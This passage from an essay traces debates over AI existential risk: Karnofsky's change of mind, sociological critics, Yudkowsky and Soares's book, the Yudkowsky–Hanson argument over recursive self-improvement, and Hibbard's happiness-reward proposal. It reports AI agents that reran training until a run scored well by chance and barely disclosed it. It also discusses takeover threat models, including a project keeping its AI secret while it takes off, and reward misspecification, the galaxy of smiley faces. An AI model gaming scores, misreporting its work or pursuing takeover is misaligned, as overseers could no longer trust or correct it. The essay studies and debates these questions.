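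Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. His friends' colleagues seemed uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss it. When he skimmed *Superintelligence* before publication, he thought its message was clearer than the institute's but very similar, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and none of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist and that no academic field was responsible for the question.

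Karnofsky had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and their workings very hard to inspect. He softened his general distrust of untested plans, which had supported his first objection, though he still thought feedback very valuable. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes his shift from sceptic to advocate. That year he made AI risk a major priority for Open Philanthropy's grants, calling the area an outstanding opportunity in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

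Karnofsky's account supports Yudkowsky on an important point, and it carries more weight because Karnofsky had expected to find the opposite. He reported that some researchers were calm because they had not considered the argument, and that others kept quiet to protect their reputations. But much of his evidence was second-hand, from friends describing their colleagues. Over the same years he had grown closer to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had taken up AI risk early. He acknowledged that his changes of mind had influenced one another.

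### Critics who explain the argument by its origins

Other critics were more interested in why people believed the argument. James Hughes, a sociologist and leading transhumanist, wrote a chapter on millennial thinking for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 volume that also contained Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. Millennialism is the belief that the present world will soon end and a perfect one will replace it, often with the help of a redeemer. Hughes counted hopes for the Singularity among its modern forms. He warned that such beliefs encourage excessive optimism or despair, fatalism, and faith that a chosen few will save everyone. He did not conclude that the dangers were imaginary, and he thought the same beliefs could also move people to prevent a catastrophe.

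The description fits Yudkowsky in 2000, when he wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible with a handful of colleagues. It fits his later argument less well, because there he predicted disaster from particular mistakes that careful builders could avoid. But in 2004 he still expected his own small group to save the world.

Fisher and Severini trace the present belief that general AI is imminent to the Singularitarian movement. They note that critics have often accused Kurzweil of religious argument because he calls the Singularity humanity's destiny, but suggest that people who claim only that the transformation is likely may have kept some of the same assumptions about the direction of history. They argue that disagreements over AI's future depend on such assumptions at least as much as on technical knowledge. Their warning is useful for any forecast based on curves of accelerating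 progress, although Yudkowsky told Horgan that he put no faith in them.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a much more hostile case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a movement that hopes to spread intelligence through the universe), Rationalism (here, the community around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in their members and ideas, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and supply the reasons for building general AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, draws attention to their argument that the bundle promises utopia and threatens apocalypse, and that the threat has made believers want to build the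 technology first instead of stopping them from building it.

The early history of DeepMind lends that claim some support, since Shane Legg took the danger seriously and co-founded the company anyway. The bundle is less useful for explaining who believed what. Goertzel and Yudkowsky both belong in it, and their shared ancestry cannot explain why they disagreed about whether building general AI would probably kill everyone.

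Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on where the ideas came from. They say nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so researchers should build systems for specific tasks, which engineers can test. Yudkowsky also distrusted tests of general AI, though for different reasons. Both sides give reasons not to build such a system, although they dislike each other's politics.

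In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community of people who hold these beliefs. They examined four areas in which it recruits newcomers and produces knowledge: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities reinforce one another and combine moral convictions with claims of fact. A newcomer may read about the danger on a forum, take career advice from people who believe in it, and then enter a competition that the community pays for. If so, the number of worried people in the community is weak evidence of danger, because they did not reach their views independently. The study's method shows how a belief spreads, but it reveals little about whether the belief is true.

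Some critics are hostile because they think concern about extinction draws talent and funds away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe this "distraction argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on AI safety or on AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination. About 83 per cent of collaborations joined authors of the same type, but 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabularies of both fields.

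Silva found that safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central. The figures on race partly reflect how the study sorted papers. It put each paper in a single category and defined discrimination as a topic in ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias would not have counted as safety research.

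Horgan asked Yudkowsky why it was wrong to call the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from war and climate change. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people", and that this never works. He said the way to find out whether there are goblins in the closet is to open the door and look, however childish a belief in goblins may be. Likewise, he argued, whether a self-improving AI would race ahead or stall depends on facts about algorithms. Some people will be escapists in either case, so he thought their existence was hardly evidence.

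Yudkowsky was right, but his answer also applies to his own account of AI researchers, since their complacency does not make the danger more likely. Explanations of this kind can only reduce the weight given to someone's opinion. Ahmed and colleagues offer a reason to discount the community's alarm, and Yudkowsky offers a reason to discount outsiders' lack of concern.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

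Yudkowsky made his largest appeal to the public in September 2025, in a book with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its central argument has not changed since 2008. It holds that a superintelligence indifferent to people would destroy them, and that its makers would have only one chance to get it right.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives a new account of how AI gets its goals. In 2008 Yudkowsky had imagined programmers who write down the wrong goal. The book describes modern AI as something that companies grow by training, without understanding what they have produced, and compares the process with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, training an AI to behave well may leave it with desires that only happened to go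 with good behaviour during training.

Yudkowsky's practical advice has reversed. In 2001 he opposed regulation and wanted his institute to build a friendly AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. In 2016 he told Horgan that he did not see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long. The book calls for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, with controls on advanced computer chips and a willingness to destroy forbidden data centres by force. It does not offer a design for a friendly AI.

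Reviewers disagreed more about the argument than about the writers' sincerity. In the *Guardian*, David Shariatmadari praised the book's clarity and took its warning seriously. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular in the Rationalist community, thought the basic case for danger was strong but disliked the book's fictional story of an AI takeover. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in physics, attacked the book in *The Atlantic*. He considered superintelligence a fantasy and thought that people who warn about it help AI companies by making their products seem more powerful than they are.

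The most damaging reviews came from people who take the risk seriously. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book does too little to defend the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion, although the claim that people get only one chance seems to depend on it. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, also criticised the assumption of a sudden jump, arguing that if AI improves in steps, developers can study each generation and use it to help make the next one safe.

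Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the first AI able to overpower humanity will be in a situation that no weaker AI has been in, so good behaviour beforehand proves little. This argument applies even if AI improves gradually, since gradual progress would also eventually produce such an AI. But it does not rule out learning useful things from earlier systems, and progress over years would give people much more time to do so than the days or weeks Yudkowsky had once imagined.

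## How fast a self-improving AI would gain ability: the dispute with Robin Hanson

Collier and MacAskill were reopening an argument from 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. That November and December, the two debated there whether one AI project could improve its machine so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, a rise they nicknamed "foom". Neither convinced the other. They debated again in person in 2011, and the 2013 book of their exchanges ends with a long technical report in which Yudkowsky tried to restate the question.

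Hanson thought economic growth could speed up enormously and that machines might cause it. However, he doubted that the gains would stay in one place.

### Two sets of precedents

By Hanson's estimates, the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years while people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years once they had industry. The growth rate rose about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. A third change on that scale would make the world economy double every three weeks to three months. Two past changes are very few to generalise from, but they show that the growth rate can rise sharply.

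Hanson also noticed that the first farmers and the first industrialists did well from those changes, but other people copied them or traded with them, and no single village or firm ended up owning the world. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily as people came to share standards. He contrasted it with a much older case, in which one form of life seems to have removed every trace of its rivals.

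Yudkowsky thought such older cases were the relevant ones. He counted two successful takeovers of the world, the origin of life and the arrival of human brains. He deliberately left out farming and industry because neither changed what was making the improvements. Natural selection built brains, which did not in turn make natural selection work any better. People then used their brains to improve tools and knowledge, but could not redesign the brain itself. Every figure in Hanson's series comes from a period when the human brain hardly changed. An AI that rewrote itself would improve its own ability to make improvements, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for the old growth rates to hold after that.

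Hanson distrusted this reasoning because it used new concepts, such as recursion, that nobody had tested on familiar cases. He preferred concepts that economists had already used to explain how innovations spread. This preference is reasonable, but it favours the conclusion that the future will resemble the cases economists have studied. Yudkowsky compared only two takeovers, so almost any feature they shared could look like the cause.

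### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes a chain of such tools loops back to its start, so that each round of improvement helps the next. When the chain is short and each tool greatly improves the next, all the tools can improve quickly together. Hanson called these bursts of improvement "storms" and wrote that they usually run out soon, and that no more than three in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool plans to start a storm, keep the improved tools to itself, and emerge when it can undercut nearly every industry. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

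Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something as important as the invention of brains. He added that he would be suspicious if its managers talked about return on investment, because people who expected to take over the world would not talk that way.

Hanson then offered the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. Engelbart assembled a skilled team, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared on-screen editing. He understood earlier than almost anyone what such tools would look like. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

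Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. A useful tool needs a few big ideas and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. If that holds for AI, a small team with a brilliant design will still depend on a larger community for the small ideas.

Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's project was "insufficiently recursive". The mouse made it easier to edit a document, but it didn't speed up the brains that had to think of the next invention. Suppose a toolmaker spends a fifth of the week on typing, drawing and looking things up, and new tools reduce that time to nothing. The toolmaker then works 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast, and improving those tools further saves no more time. An AI that improved its own thinking would speed up the other four-fifths of the work.

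Both explanations predict that Engelbart would fail, so his failure does not favor either one. Yudkowsky expected a machine that does the thinking itself to escape Engelbart's limit, but Hanson said he did not see why AIs would gain more from their earlier successes than teams of people with tools do.

### One winner or many

Hanson also listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead, using makers of lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. The gap widens if some firms have far more resources, if each win makes the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows if firms buy parts from one another, follow common standards, or can see and copy what the others are doing. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added several, including how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to make its next improvement. They agreed on which factors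 matter in general but disagreed about how strongly each would apply to AI.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most about design. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights. He thought a well-designed mind would need so little data and computing power that a few programmers could teach it, and it could learn from a large store of electronic text later. He thought Cyc, the common-sense database, recorded what people say but didn't capture their ability to learn. Hanson admired Cyc because he thought a capable mind consists largely of a great many things it knows.

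In the same list of positions, Yudkowsky explained why he did not think a week absurdly short. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered the range from a week to a century narrow when measured in a machine's steps, and saw no reason for progress to fall at the end that people find comfortable. He also said that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

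Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of. One reader cited Apple's success with confidentiality agreements, and another observed that Google "leaks like a sieve" but had never, as far as they knew, leaked its source code. Over two years, Yudkowsky's scenario therefore needs secrecy as well as rapid improvement, which makes it less probable than the argument about machine speed suggests.

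Another reader predicted something more gradual than either scenario. A machine might learn to tidy up the loops in its own code but gain from that only once. Machines would automate more and more of their own improvement, and people might keep reviewing the code for a while even after the machines could manage without them. Yudkowsky answered that he had already made the point about one-off gains, with the example of a compiler that speeds up its own code. He did not address the rest of the prediction, which describes the AI laboratories of 2026 quite well.

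### Returns on thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the technical report at the end of the 2013 book, was Yudkowsky's attempt to get past the exchange of analogies. He recast the question as one about returns on investment. He asked how much extra thinking someone would get back from putting a given amount of thinking into making minds larger, faster or better designed, and whether the return would hold up when they reinvested it.

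Some of Yudkowsky's evidence came from human evolution. Large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, yet human ancestors evolved ever larger ones over millions of years. He took this to mean that the benefits of a larger brain kept outweighing these drawbacks, since otherwise natural selection would have stopped enlarging it. A critic can answer that the benefits came from hunting, talking and competing with other people, and that none of these activities involved designing a brain.

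Computer chess is harder to interpret. For a long time, each doubling of a chess program's speed added a roughly constant number of points to its rating. The returns look steady when measured per doubling but poor when measured per unit of computing, because each equal gain takes twice as much computing as the last. Progress in computer chips is ambiguous too. Chips improved exponentially while the engineers' brains stayed the same, so engineers who thought faster with every new chip might have done far better. But chip companies also employed more and more engineers to keep up that pace, which suggests that each improvement was harder to find than the one before.

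Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the curve it believed in and say which curves the historical record rules out. He did not settle on a curve himself. His report also does not answer Hanson's main question, because high returns on thinking could benefit twenty laboratories at once as easily as one.

### The calculation

Researchers now often express the returns as a single number, *r*, which is the number of times AI ability doubles when total research to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and an AI with twice the ability does it twice as fast.

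To double ability, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of ability therefore requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the doubling before it. But the AI doing that research is now twice as fast, so the time needed is

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as for the last doubling. If *r* is exactly 1, the greater difficulty and the greater speed cancel out, and ability doubles at regular intervals. The value 1 is a threshold here, much as it was for *k* in the comparison with Fermi's pile. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

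| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 25 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | about 3.3 years |

Small differences in *r* matter a great deal over ten doublings, but crossing the threshold does not by itself produce a hard takeoff. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling is shorter than the last, but it takes six doublings for the pace to become twice as fast as at the start. The formula gives infinite ability after about nine years, so it must fail before then. A takeoff within weeks would require either a very short first doubling or a much greater speedup in research than this.

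In 1996, Yudkowsky calculated that each doubling would take half as long as the last, assuming that every doubling needs the same amount of work. This case lies beyond the end of the table because no finite value of *r* gives a ratio as low as one half.

Nobody knows *r* well. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, worked with values from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the middle of the range at about 1.2. At the bottom of that range each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at the top only three-fifths as long, so the range includes both progress that quickly slows and an explosion. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. *r*, like *k*, could also fall below 1 as the easier discoveries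 run out.

### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

The calculation counts only thinking and leaves out the experiments AI researchers run, which need chips. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that did the first half ten times as fast would make the whole project about 1.8 times as fast, and an infinitely fast AI would only make it twice as fast. The same arithmetic limited the gains from Engelbart's mouse.

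The laboratories behave as if chips were scarce. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. It also reports that the company restricted work on its strongest models in August 2026 for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on those models fell by 59 per cent, and other models took up about 85 per cent of what this freed. If the company's researchers had run out of useful experiments, more of those chips would have sat idle.

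On the other side, a more capable AI might choose better experiments, learn as much from smaller ones, or write faster code, which is as good as having more chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test of coding ability in which each new model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 the company's model made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the small program had a lot of room for improvement, and people have already worked hard on the code that trains the largest models.

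Anthropic also argues that AI can advance without flashes of genius, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. The company writes that the speed of this work depends largely on how quickly researchers can run experiments and how many they can run at once. If so, a machine needs less creativity to take over the work than many people suppose, but the supply of chips would soon limit how much faster it could go.

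### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to become very good at programming and then gradually take over more of the research, but their forecasts diverged after that.

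Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while those at universities more often expected obstacles that would require a new idea. Eleven of the 25 interviewees named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Field and colleagues found some scepticism about explosive growth, on technical grounds, in 16 of the interviews. Many people who took the danger seriously therefore also doubted that growth would be explosive.

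The company researchers have seen more of the latest systems, but their employers gain from high expectations, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such firms. University researchers have incentives too. One student said that anyone who raised the subject in academic circles risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". The sample is small and not random. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants.

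The interviews also bear on Hanson's claim that innovations leak. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, because a company would not want to help its competitors and would rather spend its chips on its own research. Only a fifth expected companies to release such models. Some answers were closer to Hanson's view. One researcher at a leading company saw "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, because a laboratory knows much less about other industries than the people who work in them. A few expected departing employees, spies and independent discovery to spread the knowledge whatever the companies wanted.

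### What AI can now do in AI research

Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Tests published the following year support that expectation.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two teams' unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The teams then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

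The agents proposed ideas much like the original researchers' but abandoned them after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. As instructed, they got reviews from other AI systems, but none of those reviews recommended acceptance through dozens of revisions. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Each finished with time to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one test with a different company's model produced nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, which may have made them harsher. But grader bias can't explain why the agents broke explicit rules, such as those on length.

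*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test with a clearer target. Owen and Bye chose a recent training method, invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen it to invent something as good. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain once Owen and Bye allowed for the extra time its method took. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 invented a method that did not improve performance.

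Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups. A person would have to check everything the models reported, so they would save less time. Newer models, which had probably been trained on text about the human method, did better but still fell short, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

On tasks with a fixed score, AI does much better. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked models to find ways of training a small language model in fewer steps. The best models did much better than the rest, though none found a fundamentally new method. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents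 closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

The laboratories' figures on their own work are impressive but hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its programs, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic considers the eightfold figure almost certainly too high as a measure of productivity, and suspects that the staff's estimate is somewhat high too.

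By mid-August 2026, AI agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 working days of labour for every one done by people. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. People still chose the priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output.

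So far, AI has taken over much of the work of getting from a good question to a result. People still choose the question and judge whether the answer is worth anything, so the pace still depends partly on them. The formula for *r* describes AI improving itself without that human involvement, which nobody has yet achieved.

People close to the work expect that to change soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. There is also some evidence that AI judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how the work turned out, rated the AI's choice above the researcher's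 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But the test used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so it does not show that the models have better judgement than researchers in general.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is unconvinced. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that some systems already modify parts of their own machinery, but compares them with attempts to create life from simple chemicals. Biologists can make many of the components of a cell, but after seventy years of trying they still can't make them sustain one another. He also asks what score a machine could have maximised to get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. The comparison with biology is a good reminder that a process may not run by itself even if each step has been automated separately. The question about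 Newton is a weaker argument against self-improvement, because AI could make itself much more capable through thousands of ordinary improvements, which is how Hanson thought most progress happened.

### How the predictions have fared

Hanson has been more accurate about what AI would need. Yudkowsky expected a small team with deep insights to build it using modest data and computing power, but the leading systems learned from an enormous share of what people have written and run on chips that cost billions of dollars.

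Hanson also expected no project to get far ahead, and so far none has. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the October *Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general ability, with Google's best model close behind. In cybersecurity, the best models that anyone can download were about as good as the leading companies' models of six or seven months earlier.

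Yudkowsky predicted more accurately than Hanson how general the gains would be. He expected a method of learning to matter more than a store of facts entered by hand, and the same few models now write software, prove theorems and hold conversations. Cyc, the hand-entered store of facts that Hanson favoured, has produced nothing comparable. For years Hanson also asked specialists how far their branch of AI had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. They typically told him 5 to 10 per cent, from which he calculated that the rest would take two to four centuries at that pace, a forecast that looks much too slow.

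Neither man's record on these points decides the main question. Yudkowsky's predicted jump begins when an AI can sustain its own improvement, so close competition before then does not refute him. In March 2016 Hanson's fellow economist Caplan wrote that Hanson had won the debate, and added that he would be grateful to see self-driving cars within ten years. Yudkowsky replied with a testable prediction. If an AI could pass for human in an hour's conversation that tested every ability an hour allows, and life then went on as usual for two more years, he would be "pretty shocked". He would be surprised if the world even reached that point. Today's models can pass for human in casual conversation, but there is no agreement that any has passed a test as strict as his, so it is unclear whether the two years have begun.

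Large language models did not change Hanson's mind. In a 2023 essay, he again wrote that for one AI to take over, it would have to find an unusually powerful way to improve itself, apply it across many fields, and keep improving for a long time without its owners or rivals noticing. He still thought this combination very unlikely.

### What would settle it

The first thing to measure is what limits research. A laboratory could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and AI help, and compare how much each team discovers. If extra AI help makes little difference without extra chips, self-improvement will go no faster than companies can build chip factories and power stations. Epoch AI has taken a step towards tracking how much AI research AI can do, by rating more than sixty research tasks from 0 to 5 for how far AI now automates them.

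The pace of progress is also evidence, but only if researchers can separate its causes. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. The early stages of an intelligence explosion would look like that. But AI companies' spending on chips was also rising steeply, which could have produced the same acceleration. The evidence for Yudkowsky would be much stronger if the doubling time kept shrinking while the supply of chips grew no faster than before.

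Whether one project would pull ahead depends on how its lead changes as growth speeds up. Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If ability doubles every year, its AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Hanson's forecast therefore requires knowledge to spread to rivals faster as progress speeds up, so that they catch up in weeks instead of months. If catching up still takes six months, even a laboratory that is not dominant today could end up far ahead.

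## Whether a capable machine would pursue what its makers meant: the dispute with Bill Hibbard

The harm a laboratory with such a lead could do depends partly on whether its machine would pursue what its makers meant. Yudkowsky argued about this most directly with Bill Hibbard, who usually wrote about visualisation. Neither man thought a list of rules would make a superintelligent machine safe. Hibbard thought a machine could learn the right goal from examples of happy people, but Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence built on that plan would destroy the world.

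### A machine that loves people

Hibbard (2001) set out the plan in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a three-page column for computer-graphics specialists. He expected intelligent machines within about a century. He rejected Asimov's Laws of Robotics because laws are always ambiguous, and he did not want a "super-intelligent lawyer" looking for loopholes in them. He preferred to shape the machine's goals. Animals learn because some outcomes feel good and others feel bad. A learning machine needs something that plays the same part, and Hibbard proposed human happiness.

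Under Hibbard's proposal, engineers would begin with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the finished recogniser permanently into a much more intelligent machine to supply its rewards. That machine would repeat whatever made people happy and avoid whatever made them unhappy. It could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat the predictions as rewards. Hibbard called the result unconditional love for all humans.

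Hibbard foresaw some of the ways this could go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore wanted one that behaved like a mother, who puts most effort into the child who needs it most. He thought it very dangerous to give the machine any interests of its own. He also expected the public to support a law requiring intelligent machines to love everyone, at a time when Yudkowsky opposed any regulation of AI.

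Three years later, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard no longer wanted to fix the recogniser in advance. Part of the machine would keep learning what counts as a human and as happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with its judgements. The part that acted in the world would be rewarded for happiness as those judgements currently defined it. Long-term happiness would count for much more than immediate pleasure. The machine might also keep people in its count after they died and treat them as maximally unhappy, so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people.

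### The galaxy of smiling faces

Yudkowsky's chapter on AI risk quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan as its example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it would, a superintelligence that took its rewards from the network might fill the galaxy with smiley faces the size of molecules.

A draft of the chapter was circulating by June 2006, and Hibbard answered Yudkowsky on four mailing lists. He said he had never proposed using a neural network like the one in the chapter's story about tanks. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could build a recogniser that read faces better than any human, and that a picture made of molecules would certainly not fool it. He also complained that the chapter criticised an idea he had since replaced.

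Hibbard (2006) put the objection more sharply in *Reply to AIRisk*. He said Yudkowsky contradicted himself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face, and accused him of preferring drama to reason. He added that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with a single algorithm. Reinforcement learning is a general framework that separates what a machine is rewarded for from how it learns to get those rewards, and many different algorithms could do the learning.

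Yudkowsky replied that "the AI *is* the code," not a separate reader who can check the code and send it back if it looks mistaken. The machine might know that nobody meant the tiny faces, but this knowledge would make no difference unless something in the code gave weight to what people meant. People call the faces a stupid mistake because they judge by what they want, but the faces are a success by the machine's rule. By then nobody could correct the machine, because a few human frowns would be negligible against a galaxy of smiles.

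Yudkowsky also did not accept the promise of a better algorithm as an answer. If that were enough, he wrote, he could say that friendly AI needed only a computer program and treat the choice of program as a detail. Both men were predicting how a machine that did not exist would behave, since Hibbard had no algorithm to show and Yudkowsky had no superintelligent learner on which to demonstrate the failure.

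Yudkowsky said he singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote particular people and he needed a source more formal than an email. He called the source a peer-reviewed AI journal, though it was a column in a graphics periodical. He offered to print a link to any rebuttal, and the published chapter includes a link.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

A week into the exchange, Yudkowsky made his point more clearly by distinguishing between telling two things apart and classifying them. Any computer can tell a photograph of a smiling person from a drawing of a smiley face, because the two files are different. But nothing in the drawing determines whether it belongs in the same class as the smiling person.

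Suppose, for example, that a machine detects only whether a picture shows a living person and whether it contains a mouth that curves upwards. These two features give four kinds of picture. The trainers show the machine thousands of pictures, but these include only three of the four kinds.

| Picture | Trainers' label | Rule A: a living person with a curved mouth | Rule B: anything with a curved mouth |
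|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frowning person | No | No | No |
| Boat | No | No | No |
| Molecular smiley face | Never shown | No | Yes |

A rule assigns yes or no to each of the four kinds, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The training pictures determine three of the answers, which leaves two rules, A and B. A million more photographs of people and boats would not rule out either one. A single labelled smiley face would, but a powerful machine could then produce something else that the trainers had not thought of, such as a person with a surgically fixed smile.

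Real pictures have far more features. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, a blog post that continued the argument, considered black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and the number of possible rules for sorting them is 2 raised to the power of that number. Each new labelled image halves the number of rules that still fit, but no training set anyone could collect would bring that number close to one. What a machine learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some of the fitting rules to others.

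In his last message to Yudkowsky, Hibbard pointed out that people also learn from a limited number of examples, yet they agree almost unanimously about what counts as human and could not understand one another without such agreement. He concluded that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if its reward came from agreeing with them.

Shane Legg took a position between Yudkowsky's and Hibbard's in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He agreed that maximising happy faces was a bad goal because it was too shallow to capture the intention behind it. But he thought intelligence largely consists of forming deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident. "It's not that stupid," he wrote. A superintelligence might still fill the world with faces if that were its goal.

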